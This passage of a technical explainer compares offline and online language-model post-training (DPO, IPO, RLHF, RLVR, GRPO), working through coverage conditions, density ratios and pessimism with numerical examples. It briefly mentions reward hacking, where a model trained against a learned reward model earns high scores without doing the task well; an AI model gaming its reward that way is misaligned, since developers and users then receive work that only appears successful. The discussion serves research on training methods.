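# Exploration and data coverage as limits on offline alignment methods

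## How models are trained from fixed preferences and from checked answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, decline harmful requests or solve problems correctly. This later training is called post-training or alignment. In offline post-training, the developer fits the model to a dataset gathered beforehand, usually pairs of responses with the better one marked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known offline method. In online training, the model generates new responses throughout training, and a person, another model or a checking program scores them.

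Offline training is simpler and cheaper, but it involves no exploration. The model never gets feedback on responses it generates, so it can learn little where the dataset has poor coverage, meaning that the data's source would seldom have produced the responses in question. This raises the question of whether a model can acquire capabilities that its data do not contain. It also matters for safety, because a model that never explores might be less likely to discover unwanted behaviour. The answers depend on what each kind of training computes.

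### Policies, starting models and preferences

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The model chooses a response one token at a time, but the theory usually treats the whole response as one action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this a reasonable simplification because nothing happens between one token and the next except that the text grows. The set of actions is then finite but enormous, and most actions have tiny probabilities. For example, if each token in a 200-token response has a 90% probability, the whole response has a probability below one in a billion.

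Each stage of training starts from a model that researchers call the reference policy, written π_ref. For preference training, this is usually a model already trained to imitate written demonstrations. The reference policy depends on the stage, so if a developer runs DPO and then online training, the DPO-trained model is the reference policy for the online stage.

People find it easier to compare two responses than to give either a score, so preference data consist of comparisons. The standard way to connect them to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that

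P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the data. The model also rules out circular preferences, where people favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

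### The objective and its solution

Most of the methods discussed here start from one objective, which is to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), again over responses drawn from π. This version is the "reverse" KL, and estimating it takes samples from the model as it currently stands, whereas the forward version, with the two models swapped, needs samples only from the starting model. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among responses on which the reward estimate is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

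The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Dividing by β and writing out the averages gives

J(π)/β = Σ π(y) · [r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = Σ π(y) · log[π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

Now let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is a proper probability distribution, since dividing by Z makes it sum to one. Substituting Z · π*(y) for the numerator inside the logarithm leaves

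J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

The term log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) gives the same proof in full.

The ideal model is the starting model reweighted by reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with starting probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and rewards 0, 1 and 5. With β = 0.5, the unnormalized weights are 0.9, 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.74, and 0, so the new probabilities are about 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The third response keeps a probability of 0 even though it has by far the highest reward. No choice of β changes that, because the formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, and the third response starts at 0.

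Real networks almost never assign a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is a matter of degree. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 1 higher than its rivals' becomes more likely relative to them by a factor of e^10, or roughly 22,000. That is enough to make a response common if it started with a probability of one in a thousand, but one that started at 10^(−12) would still appear only about twice in a hundred million samples.

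### DPO and IPO

Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by running the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z, which sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. What remains is a prediction of human preferences in terms of the policy alone, so one can train the policy directly to predict them. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

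L = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Suppose that, for one pair with β = 0.1, training has brought the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected response's to −3. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the starting model, and the rejected one about one twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 · (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the model's implied probability that people prefer the chosen response is σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. When training began, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2 = 0.693. The gradient still pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight of β · (1 − 0.622), which shrinks as the margin grows. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss.

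The recipe is to sample two responses per prompt from the starting model, have people pick one, and then minimize the loss over the resulting dataset. In practice, developers often reuse a public dataset that another model produced. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the starting model on the chosen responses in that case, to reduce its mismatch with the model that produced the data. Either way, the dataset gains no new responses once training begins. The loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but it has no explicit KL term and compares the trained model with the starting model only on the responses in the dataset.

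The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DPO and its relatives as solving the same problem as reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the same data. That is right about the ideal optimum. A finite dataset is another matter, and Azar and colleagues found a weakness even before coverage comes into it. If every recorded comparison favours y over y′, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data perfectly only with an infinite gap in reward, and the optimal policy then gives y′ zero probability however large β is. A pair with a single label always looks unanimous in this way, even if one person in five would have chosen differently. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

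L = (log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ))², with τ in the role of β.

IPO therefore has a target for the gap. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which is already the gap in the worked example, so IPO would leave that gap unchanged while DPO would keep widening it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older approach keeps the reward as a separate model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a three-step procedure. First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons), and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model started as the imitation-trained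 network, with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Third, the language model generated responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to increase the score minus a KL penalty.

That last step counts as online training, because the responses come from the model as it changes. But its 31,000 prompts carried no human labels. All the information about people's preferences came from the comparisons gathered earlier, which the reward model extended, rightly or wrongly, to new responses. A developer can also collect comparisons on the improved model and refit the reward model. OpenAI did some of this, though most of its comparisons came from the imitation-trained models. Below, "RLHF" means the standard version in the theoretical literature, which fits the reward model once on a fixed dataset and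 then samples online. Song and colleagues also adopt this version.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct by comparing its final answer with a known solution or running its code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such checks. RLVR uses the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier. In *Tulu 3*, a correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none, with the KL penalty subtracted in both cases. The prompts were about 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 instructions with checkable constraints.

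With a right-or-wrong reward, the solution derived above multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the correct responses keep the proportions they had to one another under the starting model. As β shrinks, π* approaches the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out. This is the exact optimum for a single prompt taken alone. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one problem also changes how it responds to others, which the formula does not account for.

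The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs a second network, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt, so that a response gets credit only for beating expectations. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of response i, meaning the weight with which training pushes its probability up or down, is

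A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16 answers. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(4 · 12)/16 = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The positive and negative values cancel, since each set adds up to 6.93 in size. If only one answer were correct, it would get +3.87 and the others −0.26 each, so a rare correct answer is weighted heavily.

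If no answer is correct, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. The numerator of each advantage and the standard deviation it is divided by are then also 0, so implementations guard against dividing by zero and return an advantage of 0 for all 16 answers. The reward therefore contributes no gradient on that prompt. If there is a KL penalty, it can only pull the model back towards the starting model. The reward also contributes no gradient when every answer in the group is correct.

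Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With 16 answers, a problem the model solves 5% of the time produces an all-wrong group 44% of the time, and at a success rate of 1% the figure is 85%. At p = 0 it is 100% for a group of any size. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted each problem 64 times:

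| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems giving no gradient | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Larger groups help most with problems that the model rarely solves or rarely fails. At a success rate of 5%, the chance of a unanimous group falls from 81% with 4 answers to 4% with 64, whereas for a problem solved half the time, it is only 12.5% even with 4 answers. Bay and Yearick describe 11.2% of the problems as silent at every group size, made up of 7.2% that the Llama model always solved and 4.0% that it never solved in 64 attempts. A problem with a true success rate of one in a thousand would go unsolved in 64 attempts 94% of the time, so a large enough group would presumably include a correct answer for some of that 4%. Generating such large groups would take a lot of computation, and the formula can't be used to identify which problems would benefit.

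Variants of GRPO change the arithmetic without removing this limit. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples replacements. This avoids wasted updates but yields no correct answers to problems the model never solves. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used DAPO and also dropped the KL penalty to encourage exploration. This lets the model move further from its starting point, but new responses still come only from ordinary sampling.

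### Differences that are often run together

The choice between DPO and GRPO is separate from whether training is offline or online, and from whether it uses human preferences or checked answers. The DPO loss works with any pairs, however they were produced. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a learned reward model and no verifier in the training loop, while *Tulu 3* ran RLVR with PPO. The differences that matter for exploration therefore lie outside the choice of loss.

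One difference between training methods is where the responses come from. They can come from a fixed dataset, from the current model, or from a copy of the model that is updated periodically. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained with DPO and copied the current model into the response generator every s updates. Training is fully online when s is 1 and offline when the model is never copied. They also tried values of 5, 10 and 100. Offline responses can also come from the model itself, if they were generated before training began, but they become less representative of its current output as training proceeds.

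A model can train on new responses without new labels, meaning fresh judgements from whatever defines good and bad for the task. In RLHF, the model generates new responses during training, but a frozen reward model supplies every score. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a form of online DPO in which the labels are new as well, because at each iteration the current model produces two responses and another language model judges which is better.

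The reward can come from people, a learned model or a verifier. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where a model earns high scores without doing the task well. A verifier is harder to fool, but it only marks answers right or wrong, so it cannot rank one wrong answer above another and gives no training signal when every answer is wrong. People can still pick the better of two bad answers, and a learned reward model will usually give sixteen wrong answers sixteen different scores. The missing signal is due to the right-or-wrong reward rather than GRPO, and it also affects DPO. When Lanchantin and colleagues built DPO pairs from verified mathematics answers, they had to skip any prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong, which was roughly half of the mathematics samples in each batch in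 one set of runs.

| Method | Who generates the responses | New labels during training | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | The starting model or another source, beforehand | No | People |
| RLHF | The current model | No, only scores from a frozen reward model | A model fitted to people's comparisons |
| Online DPO | The current model | Yes, with an annotator model or a verifier | An annotator model or a verifier |
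| Offline DPO on verifier-labelled pairs | The starting model, beforehand | No | A verifier |
| RLVR | The current model | Yes | A verifier |

Online DPO can also use a frozen reward model, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for open-ended instructions. In that case, it belongs with RLHF in the column for new labels.

If an RLVR model does better than an offline DPO model, the cause might be fresh responses, fresh labels or a more reliable reward. The comparison alone cannot show which, because the methods differ in all three. Training offline DPO on verifier-labelled pairs makes the comparison fairer, since both methods then get their reward from the same source. It still doesn't separate fresh responses from fresh labels, because a verifier that checks new responses necessarily issues new labels. Comparing offline DPO with RLHF does separate them, since both use the same human comparisons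 and only RLHF trains on new responses, but RLHF adds a fallible reward model.

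## What it means for data to cover a behaviour

Measuring coverage means comparing two policies. Write μ for the data source, meaning the policy that generated the dataset, and π for a target policy that training is supposed to reach. The density ratio of a response is

π(y|x) / μ(y|x),

its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. A ratio near 1 means that the source produces the response about as often as the target would. A large ratio means that the target relies on something the source rarely produces.

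Suppose the data is sampled from the starting model, which gives the only correct response to a prompt a probability of 1 in 10,000. A dataset of 1,000 samples for that prompt has a 9.5% chance of containing the correct response (1 − 0.9999^1000). With 10,000 samples the chance is 63%, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. A target policy that gives the correct response a probability of 0.9 has a density ratio of 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000 relative to the starting model on that response.

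The ratio matters because it converts errors on the data into errors under the target. If a learner's estimate of the reward misses by e(y) on response y, then

Σ π(y) · e(y)² = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · e(y)² ≤ C · Σ μ(y) · e(y)²,

where C is the largest density ratio. Take an estimate that is exactly right on every response except the correct one, where it is off by 1. Its mean squared error on the source's responses is only 0.0001, which would look excellent in any test on fresh samples from that source. Under the target it is 0.9, larger by the full factor of 9,000.

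### Ratios over a whole response

A model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the density ratio is a product too. If the target gives every token twice the probability that the source does, the ratio passes a million after 20 tokens and reaches about 10^60 after 200. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) similarly shows that, in the worst case, a post-training algorithm that receives only outcome rewards may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on its starting model.

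Ordinary text is usually kinder than this. Target and source agree on most tokens, where the factor is close to 1, and a problem may have many correct answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore look at how often large ratios occur instead of how large the largest one is. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P(π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ≥ N), with y drawn from the target π.

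Cov_N is the share of the target's responses that the source is at least N times less likely to produce than the target is. Chen and colleagues prove that drawing about N responses from the source and keeping the best falls short of the target's success rate by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. In the running example, Cov_N is 0.9 for every N up to 9,000 and 0 beyond that, which is consistent with the sampling odds above.

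The KL divergence of the target from the source is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and it can be large even when the source covers nearly all of the target. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile ended up the same at every length. The KL divergence can even be infinite because of one rare event. If an event with probability 1 in 10,000 does not occur in a dataset, a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. This makes the KL divergence infinite, although the model covers all but one ten-thousandth of the target's probability.

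### Four coverage conditions

Guarantees for learning from fixed data depend on an assumption about these ratios, and the assumptions differ mainly in which policies the data must cover.

The most demanding condition, which Song and colleagues credit to Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári (2008), is that one number C bounds the density ratio for every policy, prompt and response. Some policy puts all of its probability on the source's rarest response, so the condition amounts to the source giving every response a probability of at least 1/C, and C can't be smaller than the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Under this condition, a learner can estimate the value of any policy with an error at most C times larger than on the data, and can then safely pick whichever policy looks best. DPO needs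 coverage of this kind, according to a theorem by Song and colleagues. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, consider it extremely hard to satisfy in practice, because the number of responses grows exponentially with their length.

A weaker condition bounds the ratio only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the starting model. This suits RLHF, whose penalty limits how far the trained model can move. With learned rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, for instance, Song and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most 20. They also show that RLHF falls short of the best policy by at most the order of C · √ε, where ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the source's responses and C is the largest ratio within that distance. However, C can still be very large. A policy can give 10% of its probability to a response with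 a density ratio of 22,000 and have a KL divergence of only 0.9, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over all the policy's responses.

A still weaker condition requires coverage of only the optimal policy, so that π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) never exceeds some number C*. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, call this single-policy concentrability. When C* = 1, the data come from an expert who already acts optimally, and higher values allow other behaviour to be mixed in. The dataset can omit most bad responses, and a learner can still come close to the optimal policy if it discounts responses it has rarely seen, a rule called pessimism that is explained below. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism for this, because the KL divergence can be small even when some ratios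 are huge.

These conditions all treat responses as unrelated to one another, whereas a network generalizes between them. The fourth condition allows for this by describing each response with a list of numbers, its features, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the dataset compares only the first two. If the data show that the reward for (½, ½) is 4.5 higher than for (1, 0), then the reward for (0, 1) must be another 4.5 higher, because the features change by the same amount again. The missing response has an infinite density ratio for any target that gives it positive probability, but the data still determine its reward relative to the others.

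*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines feature coverage as the smallest C for which the target's features vary, in every direction, at most C times as much as the source's. If the source splits its probability evenly between the two observed responses and the target splits it evenly among all three, C is about 2.7. Feature coverage never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be far smaller. It too can apply to every policy or only to the best one. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves that if the data cover the best policy in this sense, and the reward and state transitions are linear in the features, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs.

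What the data covers then depends on the features. If each response has its own feature, the learner can't learn anything about one response from observing another. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove a lower bound. On the hardest such problems, any learner restricted to n comparisons of responses from the starting model has an error, measured in KL divergence, of at least the order of C/n once n is large. When coverage is poor, any such learner therefore needs more comparisons to reach the same error.

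### Three meanings of "absent from the data"

The claim that training cannot teach a behaviour absent from the data is ambiguous. "Absent" may mean that the dataset contains no example of the behaviour, that the starting model gives it negligible probability, or that it is unrelated to anything the model learns from the data.

Whether a dataset contains an example of a behaviour depends partly on luck. In the running example, about nine in ten datasets of 1,000 samples would lack the correct response, but 100,000 samples from the same model would almost certainly include it.

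Negligible probability is a property of the model, and the concept underlies the view, which *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes as prominent, that reinforcement learning mostly makes successful behaviours already latent in the model more common. But there is no natural cut-off below which a probability is negligible. Language models choose tokens through a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, so every token, and therefore every string, has a probability above zero unless the developer's sampling settings discard unlikely tokens. Theorists often assume, as Xiong and colleagues do, that the trained policy has the same support as the starting model, meaning the same set of possible responses. Taken literally, this assumption rules out nothing for a softmax model. What counts as negligible has to depend on how many samples one can draw and on what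 one can learn about the failures from the reward.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing a specific film quote. When only the exact string earned a reward, Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quote about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The models also differ in size, so this result does not show how high the starting probability must be. A response with a probability of 0.5% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples more than 99% of the time, so a larger run might have succeeded. Clay and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for strings that resembled the quote. They conclude that sufficiently detailed and accurate rewards can teach behaviours that have negligible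 probability at the start, because rewarding each near miss shifts the model towards the target and makes the next improvement easier to find.

To be unrelated to the data is the strongest kind of absence, and the hardest to establish. It is a failure of feature coverage, and nobody can read a large network's features off its dataset. The three meanings come apart on cases like these:

| Behaviour | No example in the dataset? | Negligible under the starting model? | Unrelated to what the data teach? |
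|---|---|---|---|
| The correct response above, which 1,000 samples happened to miss | Yes | No, if 100,000 samples are affordable | Depends on what the other samples show |
| An expert's solution in the dataset that the model would almost never write | No | Yes | No |
| An insult, when the preference data contain only polite replies but earlier training text was full of insults | Yes | Probably not | No, if earlier training counts |
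| The product of two new 12-digit numbers, after training on other multiplications | Yes | Probably, if the model must answer without working | No |
| A random 12-character password that appears nowhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coverage also depends on which data are meant, as the insult example shows. A preference dataset is small next to the text a model has already learned from, and a behaviour missing from the preference data may be common in that text. In the multiplication example, the model may almost never guess the product outright, but if it writes out the steps, each one can be familiar, and the density ratio over the whole solution may be modest. The password is the clearest example of a behaviour that is truly absent, even though a softmax model could in principle produce it. If the model spread its guesses evenly over letters and digits, it would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts on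 average.

### Why errors concentrate where data are thin

Poor coverage tends to push a learner's errors in a particular direction, which is a bigger problem than missing information alone. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning found this when they trained simulated robots on recorded behaviour.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. The standard update moves this estimate towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The maximum is taken over all actions, including those that never appear in the dataset for state s′, and the network's estimates for those actions are guesses. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.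 They attribute it to missing data, to skewed estimates of what happens next when few transitions are recorded, and to a training loss weighted towards the situations most common in the dataset.

Random errors lead to systematic overestimation here because taking the maximum selects estimates that are too high. Suppose 100 untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking action will appear to be worth about 2.5. The update then copies that inflated value into the estimate for the preceding state, and later updates spread it to earlier states.

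Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a standard algorithm called DDPG. In one experiment, they trained two agents at the same time on identical data, which only one of them collected. The other agent did much worse in every trial. Training on a million steps of expert data did not help, because the agent overestimated the value of actions the expert would not have taken and soon began choosing them. The value estimates were unstable even with a dataset that was deliberately noisy and varied.

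An agent that generates its own data recovers from such mistakes because it tries the actions it overestimates, sees the poor results and lowers its estimates. An agent trained on a fixed dataset can't make this correction, so Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the agent to actions resembling those in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extended the comparison to several Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had generated the data, and a version of the restricted method outperformed the existing algorithms.

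When the whole response counts as a single action, there are no later steps for an error to spread through. Jin and colleagues show that the selection problem remains. Let r̂ be the estimated reward, â the option with the highest estimate and a* the option that is truly best. Since r̂(â) ≥ r̂(a*),

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ [r̂(â) − r(â)] + [r(a*) − r̂(a*)].

The last bracket is ordinary uncertainty about the best option, and it averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The other bracket is the overestimate of the chosen option. It does not average zero, because the overestimate is part of why the learner chose that option. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, and it can be severe even when the data cover the best option very well. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a case in which the best option always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the dataset, while each alternative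 gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If an alternative appears only once and gives a reward of 1, its average is 1, so a learner that compares averages will choose it over the best option.

### Pessimism

Pessimism removes the overestimate by judging each option at the low end of what the data allow. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies a suitable margin. After n trials, the true average lies within

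b = √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that option A has averaged 0.60 over 1,000 trials and option B has averaged 0.75 over 4. At 95% confidence, the margins are 0.04 and 0.68, so the lower bounds are about 0.56 and 0.07. A learner that goes by averages picks B, and a pessimistic learner picks A. (Rashidinejad and colleagues widen the margin slightly so that the bounds hold for all options at once, which does not change the choice here.)

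The guarantee takes one line to derive. If every true value lies within its margin, then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*),

where â is now the option with the highest lower bound. The loss is at most twice the margin on the best option, however badly the data cover the rest. This is why coverage of the optimal policy alone can be enough. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the expected loss is of the order of √(C*/N) for N samples, leaving out logarithms. Their theorem applies once N reaches 8 · C* · log N. With the correct response at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1.1 million samples, which would include the response roughly 110 times.

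In the example, how much the learner can lose through pessimism depends on which option is better. If A is better, the learner loses at most 0.09. If B is better, the bound on its loss exceeds 1, which guarantees nothing. B would need only about 50 trials at its current average for its lower bound to overtake A's, but an offline learner can't run them. Jin and colleagues point out that pessimism flips the sign of the bonus that online algorithms use to encourage exploration. An optimistic learner adds the margin, tries B because it might be excellent, and soon finds out whether it is. Whether it makes sense to avoid uncertainty or seek it depends on whether new data will arrive. Jin and colleagues also prove that uncertainty about the optimal policy sets a minimum loss for any offline algorithm.

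Pessimism isn't always the best use of fixed data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the optimal action is known to make up more than half of the dataset, copying the most common action works better than pessimism.

Xiong and colleagues apply pessimism to preference data for language models by subtracting an uncertainty term from the learned reward. The term is large for responses whose features differ from those the comparisons cover, and their guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in those features. Estimating this uncertainty for a full-sized network is much harder. Song and colleagues note that an earlier pessimistic method for preference data, with guarantees for more general reward models, is computationally intractable. The usual KL penalty is a rough substitute because it depends only on distance from the starting model, so a response that model rarely gives receives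 the same penalty whether people have judged it a thousand times or never.

### When coverage is still not enough

In problems with several steps, even data that cover every policy can leave a learner unable to choose well. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove this under two assumptions that seem favourable to the learner. The first is concentrability, the multi-step counterpart of the all-policy condition, which means that no policy can visit any combination of state and action more than C times as often as it appears in the data. The second is realizability, which means that the learner's list of candidate value functions includes the correct one. Foster and colleagues construct problems with S states, two actions, two candidate functions and C no larger than 16. Any algorithm with fewer than on the order of S^(1/3) samples does badly on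 at least one of these problems, so the amount of data required grows without limit as S increases.

In their construction, the learner makes a single choice. Leaving discounting aside, one action has a known payoff of 3/8. The other leads at random to one of many "planted" intermediate states, which pay 1 with an unknown probability α. In some versions of the problem, α is 1/4 and half of the intermediate states are planted, so the known payoff is the better choice. In others, α is 1/2 and only a quarter are planted, so the gamble is better. The dataset mixes planted states with intermediate states that no policy can reach, and does not mark which are which. In both cases, one in eight recorded transitions from the intermediate states leads to the payoff of 1 (½ · ¼ = ¼ · ½), and Foster and colleagues chose the remaining probabilities so that all the other totals match as well. Only repeated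 visits to the same intermediate state help to tell the versions apart, and repeats are rare when there are many states. A learner that could act could tell them apart by trying the gamble a few dozen times and counting the payoffs.

The irrelevant states cause the problem here, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. They also prove a version of the result in which actual policies generated all the data. The number of samples must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with C or the length of the planning horizon.

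Both results depend on random transitions between states. If transitions are deterministic, concentrability and realizability are sufficient. A stronger assumption about the candidate functions, called completeness, also restores the guarantee. Writing a response only adds tokens to the text, so the transitions are deterministic and the lower bound does not apply to a model that writes a single answer. It could matter for a model that holds a conversation or works through a long task with outside tools, because the next state then also depends on what a person or another system does.

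## Why offline preference training can go wrong outside its data

The probabilities that a model gives to its responses to a prompt must sum to one, so any probability that the responses in a dataset lose goes to responses that nobody compared. The DPO loss does not prevent this. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the dataset compares only the first two, with people preferring the first 80% of the time. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. With β = 1, the average loss is lowest when the first response is four times as likely as the second, since σ(log 4) = 0.8. The policy (0.8, 0.2, 0) achieves this, but so does (0.8m, 0.2m, 1 − m) for every m between 0 and 1, because m cancels:

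log(0.8m/0.5) − log(0.2m/0.5) = log 4.

The average loss is 0.500 for all of these policies. At m = 0.01, the model gives the third response 99% of the time, although nobody has judged that response. IPO has the same problem because its loss also depends on the trained model only through this difference, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out.

The objective behind DPO would rule out any policy that gives responses the starting model never gives, because its KL penalty for such a policy is infinite. DPO has this protection only if its fit is accurate for every possible response. Song and colleagues note that the common claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF relies on this accuracy, but supervised learning can at best be accurate on average over the responses it samples.

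### An accurate reward can still give a bad policy

The example may depend on the fact that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which leaves m completely free. Song and colleagues therefore make an assumption more favourable to DPO. The formula behind DPO gives every policy an implicit reward, and they assume that this reward is close to the true one in absolute terms, with a mean squared error of at most ε over the starting model's responses.

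Suppose β = 1, the optimal policy is (0.8, 0.2, 0), and the implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both covered responses, so that ε = 0.01. Each probability is then e^(−0.1) = 0.905 times what it should be, which gives 0.724 and 0.181. The remaining 0.095 goes to the third response. The starting model never produces that response, so the reverse KL is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. Proposition 4.1 in Song and colleagues generalizes this example by showing that whenever the starting model leaves a response uncovered, some policy meets the accuracy assumption and still has an objective of minus infinity.

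A given error in reward moves more probability to responses outside the data when β is smaller. An error of 0.1 on every covered response moves a share 1 − e^(−0.1/β) of their probability, which is 9.5% at β = 1, 63% at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 0.05, a common setting for DPO.

The proposition describes which policies the loss permits, but training may not reach the worst of them. The starting model, the network and the optimizer determine which of the tied policies training reaches. Song and colleagues leave optimization out of their theory, but they ran a simulation with 500 responses. Each response had its own parameter, so nothing learned about one applied to another. They trained DPO on 10,000 comparisons among the first 250 responses. The average probability of the other 250 rose during training, even though both groups' rewards were drawn at random from the same distribution. When responses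 share features, a similar shift can favour good responses, as the next section explains.

### When the starting model gives the response a tiny probability

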